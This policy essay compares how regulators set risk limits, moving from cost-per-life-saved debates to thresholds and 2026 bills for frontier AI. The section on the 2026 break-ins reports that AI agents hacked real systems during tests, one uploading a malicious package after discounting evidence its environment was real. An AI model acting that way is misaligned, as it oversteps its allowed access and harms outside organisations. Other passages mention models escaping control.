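Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. At the median costs, the money needed to save one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs gives the example of radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. Controlling them cost $2.8 million a year and would save at most one life a decade, which is at least $28 million per life.

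Tengs and Graham then took the 185 measures for which they had national data, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, according to Priorities in Health's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. They calculated that spending the same money differently could prevent another 60,200 deaths a year. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. That saving can exceed the original cost because some measures save more money than they cost.

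### Heinzerling's criticism and the replies

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, went back to the studies from which Tengs and Graham had taken their figures. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002), she reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Tengs had said that she and Graham assumed no implementation for only 20 of all 185 measures. They must therefore have treated at least 59 measures that the agency never implemented as at least partly in force. Money that was not being spent on those measures could not be redirected to others. No regulator had even proposed the most expensive measure in the first study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life.

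Heinzerling also found duplicates. The follow-up study lists the phosphorus plants five times. The first study lists arsenic controls at glass plants at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, because two analysts disagreed. Both studies count only deaths and omit nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature.

Her criticism most relevant to AI is of discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones. Tengs and Graham discounted future years of life by 5% a year. At that rate, a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year, since 1 ÷ 1.05⁴² = 0.13. A billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Almost any rule against a distant catastrophe would look worthless under this method.

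Tengs replied in testimony to the Senate that experts she had interviewed thought some firms might have adopted measures no regulator required. Heinzerling finds this implausible for such expensive measures. Tengs also argued that without discounting, it would always seem better to invest the money and save more lives later, so nobody would ever save anyone now. Heinzerling answers that saving lives may become more expensive, and that people can prevent some harms only by acting today.

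Tengs agreed that the research did not assess the output of regulators, although politicians and Graham had used it to criticise them. More than half of the potential to save lives was in medicine, and less than 2% came from rearranging the EPA's spending.

Economists have defended the wider method of comparing costs with benefits. Carlin (2005), in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, responds to a paper in which Heinzerling and two colleagues argued that such analysis would have given the wrong answer in three famous cases. Carlin, an EPA economist, had co-written a 1960s analysis that found against a plan to dam the Grand Canyon, one of the three cases. He concedes that in 1974 an analysis might have counted against strict limits on vinyl chloride, a workplace carcinogen, but says that current data would probably support them. He also points out that such analysis is only advisory,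 so regulators can still choose caution, and he argues that they are better off knowing when they go beyond the evidence.

The figure of 60,200 lives is too unreliable to use, but the basic argument doesn't depend on it. A large gap in what two rules cost per life saved is worth investigating, provided that easing one rule would make it possible to tighten the other.

### What consistency would mean for two kinds of AI

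Suppose a government can require £40 million of safety work a year on self-driving cars and diagnostic AI, and each extra £10 million saves fewer lives than the last. These figures are invented.

| Yearly spending | Lives saved on the roads | Lives saved in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| First £10 million | 10 | 12 |
| Second £10 million | 4 | 8 |
| Third £10 million | 1 | 5 |

If the rules require £30 million for cars and £10 million for diagnosis, they save 15 + 12 = 27 lives. Moving £10 million from cars to diagnosis raises the total to 14 + 20 = 34 at no extra cost. Moving another £10 million raises it to 10 + 25 = 35, the most this budget can achieve.

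Consistency of this kind means that the last pound spent in each sector does about as much good as it would in the other. It does not require equal spending or equal limits on risk, since the best split gives diagnosis three times as much as cars.

Real budgets are harder to move between sectors, because a carmaker that saves £10 million on testing will not give it to a hospital. The government would have to relax the rule for cars and tighten the one for hospitals, accepting some pedestrian deaths to save a larger number of patients. It would also need to know how many lives each rule saves, which its consultation on self-driving cars did not estimate. The government can move regulators' staff and ministers' time between sectors more easily than companies' money.

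### Consent and who bears the risk

People may accept dangers for themselves that nobody is entitled to impose on them. A patient can agree to a risky heart valve, which helps to justify a flexible test for medical devices. Consent also supports the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) stricter limit for the public than for workers, who at least know about the danger and are paid. It is a weaker defence of diagnostic software, since few patients know which program read their scan. It does not support letting police choose their own match settings or letting developers decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept, because passers-by and the victims of an engineered disease have not agreed to the risk.

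It also matters whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. Medical device law weighs a device's risks against its benefits to the patient, so the person who bears the risk is mostly the one who benefits. This is a good reason for having no fixed ceiling on risk in medicine. With facial recognition, the whole public may gain from arrests while a few innocent people are harmed by the errors. Senator Joseph Lieberman (2001) raised a problem of this kind when he opposed Graham's nomination to oversee American regulation. He complained that Graham's priorities left unclear how to protect a family living next to an oil refinery.

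A total can hide harm concentrated on such families. If 100 false alerts fall evenly on a million people, each person has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrongly flagged. If all 100 fall on a minority of 100,000, each member's chance is one in 1,000. Treating groups fairly therefore requires a separate limit on unequal errors, and Britain has no such limit in any of the four sectors. Fairness is also a reason not to let frontier developers set their own limits, because they keep the profits while people all over the world share the danger.

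### Rights and harm by the state

Some people think certain wrongs remain wrong however large the benefit. On this view, the EU can reasonably restrict live police scanning tightly even though it has caused no deaths. But the argument does not justify much looser conditions for searching a recording of the same crowd the next day. British police also cannot use it to defend having no limit on errors, because a right to privacy is a reason for more protection.

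Supporters of cost-benefit analysis say it can account for such values. In the Senate debate on Graham's nomination (Congressional Record, 2001), Thompson said Graham had insisted that fairness, privacy and freedom should count alongside monetary costs. Counting privacy this way protects it less than treating it as a right, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh it.

Harm by the state may need more justification than the same harm by a company, because police can detain people and nobody can switch police forces as they might switch shops. This argument supports the EU's requirement that a court or independent authority approve live scanning, but it cannot justify the American pattern, in which a pharmacy chain faced stricter treatment than immigration officers.

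A defender of the police could answer that they need fewer checks in advance because the courts and elected politicians already hold them to account. That argument would be more convincing if outsiders reliably found out about problems. Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias in the Police National Database more than a year after police chiefs did.

### Irreversibility, catastrophe and poor evidence

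Regulators can justifiably be more lenient about mistakes they can undo. Suppose a fault in a product harms ten people a month. If a regulator notices after three months and withdraws the product, the fault harms 30 people. If nobody can withdraw it, the fault harms 600 people in five years. A product that nobody can withdraw must therefore have one-twentieth the chance of such a fault to cause the same expected harm over those five years.

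This justifies somewhat easier entry for products that officials can monitor closely and switch off, such as medical AI under staged authorisation. It is also a reason for the strictest checks before the release of a powerful open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. British law, however, will require approval for a fleet of cars that the government can take off the road, and requires none for such a model.

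The possibility of catastrophe is also a reason to regulate sectors differently, even if a thousand deaths at once are no worse than a thousand separate ones. A one in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths a year, about two-thirds of the number killed on Britain's roads in 2025. One huge disaster may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it could destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors would need. The possibility of catastrophe therefore justifies stricter rules for frontier models than for cars, and a separate limit on societal risk like HSE's.

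Poor evidence is a good reason not to set a precise number. The chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than the accuracy of a skin cancer tool, so a probability limit for frontier models might create false confidence. But regulators can still set limits when estimates are uncertain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, with a margin for errors in the estimates. Poor evidence also can't excuse the lack of a limit on false alerts from police cameras, because the National Physical Laboratory has measured those alerts.

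### The case against stricter rules for frontier models

Critics of strict frontier rules say the harms are speculative and distract from real ones. In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, the technology law site SCL reports. It wanted more attention to the opportunities and to near-term risks. A think tank made a similar complaint about Britain's 2023 AI summit, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The objection is serious because attention is limited. Raman and colleagues share part of it, worrying that a focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities sidelines the harm that present systems do. Their solution was to add harms such as large-scale discrimination to the list of intolerable risks while keeping thresholds for weapons and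 cyberattacks. The hack by OpenAI's agents has also weakened the objection.

A second argument is that delay leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year. Holding it back for three months would mean 2,500 more deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a disaster killing a million people by more than 0.25 percentage points. A two-week test would mean about 380 more deaths and would need to cut that chance by only about 0.04 points. Large benefits are therefore a strong argument against long delays but a much weaker one against short tests. They would also justify less testing for a model that adds little new danger.

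Early rules can also set the wrong target. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 public consultation with 45 participants. Twenty-five called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 warned that limits on it could quickly become outdated. A bad threshold can do harm if companies focus on meeting it and officials stop looking for risks elsewhere.

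However, waiting for a better target is also risky. Özcan points out that the United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. Learning from disasters this way works badly when the first one could kill millions of people.

Carlin uses the removal of lead from petrol to illustrate a better way to deal with uncertainty. American regulators began with a partial reduction in 1973, which removed most of the lead and was probably cheap for the good it did. They removed the rest in the 1980s, when they had better data. An equivalent law for frontier models might first require developers to give testers access and report incidents, and limit risk later. Even if the law set the wrong threshold, it could still produce the evidence needed to correct it.

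### Britain's principle of regulating uses

The British government defends unequal rules on the principle, adopted in its 2023 white paper on AI, of regulating how people use AI rather than the technology itself. A face-matching program that unlocks a phone poses little danger, while similar software in a police camera can lead to a wrongful stop. Rules for each use let officials who know the sector judge the risk and avoid burdening harmless products. This is a good reason for different limits on narrow systems.

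Ministers still rely on the principle. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government told the Lords much the same in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In January it had written to 19 regulators to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

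The government's stated reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology. In the same debate, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander drew the opposite conclusion, saying that all general-purpose technologies require regulation and citing electricity, rail and nuclear power (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the nuclear case, Britain regulates both the reactors and hospitals' use of radioactive material.

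The point of use is often the wrong place to regulate general-purpose models. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will not follow rules on proper use. OpenAI's agents caused harm during testing, before anyone had put them to a regulated use. If a thousand organisations build products on one flawed model, each has to find a fault that the developer could have fixed once, and many will lack the access or expertise to find it.

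"Vast majority" also implies exceptions, and frontier models are the obvious candidates. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* reports that the government told Parliament it had empowered the AI Security Institute to test these models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception. But the institute cannot stop the release of a model that crosses one. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), says voluntary approaches are failing and wants binding law with clear mandates. Such a law is compatible with the principle of regulating uses, provided ministers admit that the principle does not cover every case.

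### Consistency in how governments set limits

Good reasons can justify different limits, so it makes more sense to ask governments for a consistent procedure than for identical limits. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage procedure in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority first announces the highest acceptable failure rate for a system and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then tests the system against that limit. They compare this to a speed limit, which tacitly accepts a certain number of accidents in return for mobility, though an announced failure rate would make this kind of choice openly.

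For an image-recognition system, the test works roughly as follows:

1. The developer takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many small random changes to it.
2. After each change, the developer records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer.
3. If these scores fit a bell curve, directly or after a mathematical adjustment, the developer calculates how often such changes would cause a mistake.
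4. The developer repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the total is within the public limit.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with an emergency braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The regulator divides that allowance between dangers such as glare and scratched lenses, according to how often each occurs. If glare is present 1% of the time and may account for half the allowed failures, the system may fail at most once in 20 million hours of glare.

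The statistics make such a strict limit impractical. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, under which 99% confidence requires ln(100) ÷ (2t²) tests, where t is the margin of error. For a failure rate of one in a billion per test, t can be at most 10⁻⁹, so at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests are needed, which would take about 73,000 years at a million tests a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. If the tests were independent and realistic, simply counting failures would require about 4.6 billion tests with no failures for the same confidence, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

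Looser limits are much easier to check. To show with 99% confidence that a police camera's false alert rate is below one in 6,000, a laboratory would need about 27,600 independent passes without a false alert, which is a large but feasible trial. Facial recognition therefore seems a good place to try publicly set failure rates. However, Levy and Perl say their method does not test fairness, so unequal error rates would need a separate limit.

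The method is much less suited to frontier models. It does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range, and language models' scores often don't fit the bell curve. Levy and Perl list general-purpose models among the problems they leave open. Their order of decisions could still apply. A public authority would first state what risk is acceptable, and a developer would then argue that its model meets that standard. They insist that developers cannot set the limit themselves.

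Many experts agree with them on that. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. The experts rated statements about thresholds for advanced AI from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
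| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Britain's current arrangement for frontier models is close to the option the experts liked least. They also did not want governments to decide alone, and generally preferred to involve several groups. They disliked the idea of a single threshold, which fits the view that limits can reasonably differ, though they were asked only about advanced AI.

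Experts from companies were less keen on outside checks. They gave an average score of 0.5 to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They also tended to oppose separate thresholds for open-weight models, which the others tended to support. The survey is a limited guide to what the public wants, because fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part and nobody asked participants directly whether thresholds were a good idea.

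A consistent procedure would require each department to publish its limit and baseline, and to explain any departure from what other sectors do. Stelling and colleagues looked for something similar in companies' safety frameworks. They scored one developer zero on both consulting the public or regulators about tolerable risk and justifying departures from other industries' norms. Ministers could be assessed on the same two criteria.

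Departments could follow this procedure and still choose bad limits, but critics would have a stated reason to challenge. A minister who said the evidence on frontier models was too poor to justify any binding limit would have to explain why HSE treats poor evidence of serious harm as grounds for precaution.

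## What the pattern predicts for frontier models

Departments could adopt such a procedure, but the cases so far suggest they will treat frontier models differently. Five predictions follow from those cases, and each could be wrong.

| Prediction | Basis in the cases | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws will set limits by capability or computing power, not probability | The EU and several US states use computing triggers, and officials avoid stating acceptable numbers of deaths | A binding law that caps the yearly probability of a defined harm |
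| Developers will write the first version | Rules in California and the EU start from companies' own frameworks | A binding public limit that comes before any developer's proposal |
| Regulators will judge risk against what already exists | Rules for cars and American medical devices do this | A cap on total risk, whatever people could already do without the model |
| Governments will exempt their own and military use | Police choose their own match settings, and California ignores lawful federal activity | A law that holds defence and intelligence agencies to the same limit |
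| Binding limits will follow a visible incident | One injured pedestrian cost Cruise its permits | A power to block models that a legislature enacts before AI has visibly hurt anyone |

A new bill that copies California's law will match several of these predictions, but this is only weak evidence because that law helped to suggest them. The prediction about visible incidents is informative only if "visible" means that a frontier model has killed or injured people whom the public can identify. AI agents broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, so any law from now on will follow an incident of some kind.

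### Thalidomide in America and Britain

Thalidomide is the best-known example of a disaster leading to a law. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug stopped babies' limbs from developing properly and harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The company withdrew it in November 1961.

American law already required drug makers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. That law also followed a disaster, when a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in 1937. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed thalidomide, repeatedly asked for better evidence, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. But the company that hoped to sell it had already sent tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and about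 20,000 patients received them. The official count of affected American children was 17.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, but by the summer of 1962 his bill had lost much of its force in committee. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal, and 87 days later President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill. The new law required drug makers to get the FDA's positive approval, prove that a drug worked, and follow tighter rules on testing it on patients.

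This fits the prediction, but the disaster did not determine everything in the law. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked well as a sedative. Kefauver already wanted that requirement, and the public reaction helped him get it.

Britain had many more victims and moved much more slowly. In 1963 the government set up a committee to which companies could voluntarily submit new drugs. Parliament did not require a licence until the Medicines Act 1968, which took effect in 1971. Two countries are limited evidence, but a disaster may produce a binding limit quickly only where a bill has already been drafted and a regulator already exists. If so, the current draft bills on frontier models matter more than their chances of passing suggest.

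### What the break-ins of 2026 changed

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models did so during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google.

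By early December neither Congress, the British Parliament nor the EU had enacted a new limit on frontier models in response. The EU sent questions under powers it already had. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with six AI companies. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

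House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That month, senators from both parties were also preparing a safety bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

The break-ins have so far changed the politics more than the law. The prediction implies this on the strict reading of "visible", because the known victims were companies. The break-ins also resemble the American thalidomide cases in that the exposure happened during testing. In response to those cases, the 1962 law gave the FDA more control over tests. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that causes harm before release.

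### The main bill before Congress

The main frontier bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill has three sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

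The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

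The verifier would judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill goes further than California's law by defining "acceptable", and its definition mentions probability. But like the rule for medical devices, it sets no ceiling on risk. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year and had a 0.5% yearly chance of killing a million people. It could pass, because its expected toll of 5,000 deaths a year is smaller than the benefit. Yet that 0.5% chance is 25 times HSE's limit for an accident killing 50 people at one industrial site.

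As the pattern predicts, developers would write the first version of the limits. Each would choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the Commerce Department would issue minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. Verifiers would propose their own methods of judging the result, which the department would approve when it licensed the verifiers. Nobody would have to state how likely a catastrophe is.

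A critical report from the verifier would not stop a release either. The developer would have 14 days to say how it planned to address the problems, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The bill does not require the developer to make the recommended changes, although the department's rules could.

The federal bill copies California's exclusion of information that is available without AI, but it also changes which kind of help counts, and that could matter more. California counts "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the federal bill counts help "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a rival's free model is publicly available, so its own model adds nothing. That would bring back the rising baseline that California's wording partly avoids.

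The prediction about exemptions also holds. The bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It would also let a developer delay publishing its report on a model released confidentially for security reasons, provided the developer sent the report to the Commerce Department. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The public thresholds do not apply to these exempt uses, although armed forces have their own rules.

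The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

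The bill defines "imminent" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a model that already poses a material risk would qualify even if no attack were about to happen. The Secretary and the courts would have to decide how likely a "material" risk must be.

The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. It targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The July version would override state laws with no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have done so for only three years, and that a safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

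### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, with California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

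The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft define catastrophe almost identically, but they differ on who is harmed by delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspended model stays off while officials and the company argue, so if the government is wrong about the risk, each week of suspension harms the company and its customers. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until a judge rules, so if the government is right, each week of argument exposes the public to the risk.

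The word "imminent" could also matter more in court. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft requires a "foreseeable, imminent risk". Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack killing more than 50 people from 1% to 2%. That increase is 50 times HSE's limit of one in 5,000, but the attack might be decades away, and a judge could reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent. This test suits a model that has just escaped its developer's control much better than one that makes disasters somewhat more likely.

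Safety advocates objected to the draft. Nathan Calvin of the group Encode was "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a model in use. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. But he thinks its provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

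The 50-person figure only determines when the law applies, as in California, so other critics were unfair to say that the draft lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. But their reaction helps explain why officials avoid publishing such numbers.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court. An official with power to shut down a company's main product could use it to punish a political opponent, and a judge is harder to pressure. The FRONTIER Act addresses this danger by requiring written reasons, time limits and later court review, which seems a better compromise when delay could be deadly. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite part of the draft.

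### Proposals from Amodei, OpenAI and Microsoft

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to the FRONTIER Act. His five principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace across the industry. Under his proposal, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a release or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he does not say how small they would have to be.

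The most specific part is the speed limit, which would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait. If the company kept it up, Lifland thinks it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the limit would gain much less time than the many years Lifland thinks safety requires.

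Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but thinks arguments over individual decisions are unavoidable, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough.

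Opponents of regulation dislike the plan for other reasons. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The leaked draft partly supports Sacks's charge, because it would have made it hard for the government to act against Anthropic. The charge fits the November plan less well, because compulsory testing and a power to block releases would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals.

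OpenAI suggested a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's essay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a proposal for developers to agree how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise that limit in steps. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower number means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of eight.

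Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is even less directly related to harm than a test of whether a model can help to make a weapon. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do after further training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan similarly argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

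Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) comes closest to the rules for cars and medical devices. It calls for mandatory rules under which governments set safety standards and test the most advanced models before release. It also proposes giving governments legal authority, in advance, to restrict access to computing power if a capability becomes too dangerous for companies to control alone. Its executive summary does not specify what result a model would need to pass. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since tests reserved for the "true frontier" might apply mainly to other companies' models.

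| Proposal | Who would set the threshold? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets a general test, and developers set their own capability thresholds | A verifier judges the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary must justify an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, through the definition of catastrophe | The Commerce Department must prove an imminent risk to a judge |
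| Amodei's plan | The government | Developers must assess risks and undergo testing, but he does not say who bears the burden when the government blocks a model |
| OpenAI's limits | Developers, by agreement | A developer must show adequate safeguards before passing each limit |
| Microsoft's framework | Governments | Developers must submit the most advanced models for government testing before release |

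None of the five proposals states a maximum probability of disaster. Even Amodei and Lifland, who disagree about how to slow AI down, are arguing over whether to limit capabilities or the computing power that companies use for research. The prediction that developers go first has also held up well, though Microsoft's proposal would contradict it if governments wrote their standards independently.

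### Reasons the pattern may break

Developers are asking for strict rules, which is fairly unusual and could produce a law without a disaster. Amodei argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one company that doesn't restrain itself can endanger the public. A careful company also has a selfish reason to want the same rules for its competitors. But a legislature that relies on developers for advice is likely to adopt their definitions, so their support makes an early law more likely, but not an independent threshold.

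Harm that crosses borders could make governments either more or less willing to regulate frontier models. A government can allow riskier cars on its own roads without endangering anyone abroad, but it can't stop an engineered disease from spreading to other countries. Countries that would suffer from another country's lax rules therefore have a reason to demand common limits. Governments can agree on a safety standard before a great disaster, as they did with the UN regulation on automated driving, although it helped that carmakers wanted to sell the same car everywhere. For AI, the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and Microsoft wants countries to practise responding to severe incidents together. Reynolds, however, argued that Britain shouldn't legislate alone because the problem is international.

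The most serious reason to expect frontier models to break the pattern is how fast they may improve. Thalidomide was on sale for about four years before its maker withdrew it, and American law changed within another year. Frontier models may leave governments less time. Hashim cites the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A government that accepted Clark's forecast would have a strong reason to act before there were victims.

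Even a law passed promptly would take time to work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers. If it licensed the first verifier at the end of that period, existing developers would have another year to hire one, so the main check on their judgement might begin about 18 months after the law passed. Officials could issue emergency orders immediately, but at first they would have to do so without the verifiers' evidence.

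The next test comes in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on safety. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If Congress still gives the government power to block dangerous models before one has killed or injured identifiable people, the prediction about visible incidents will be wrong.
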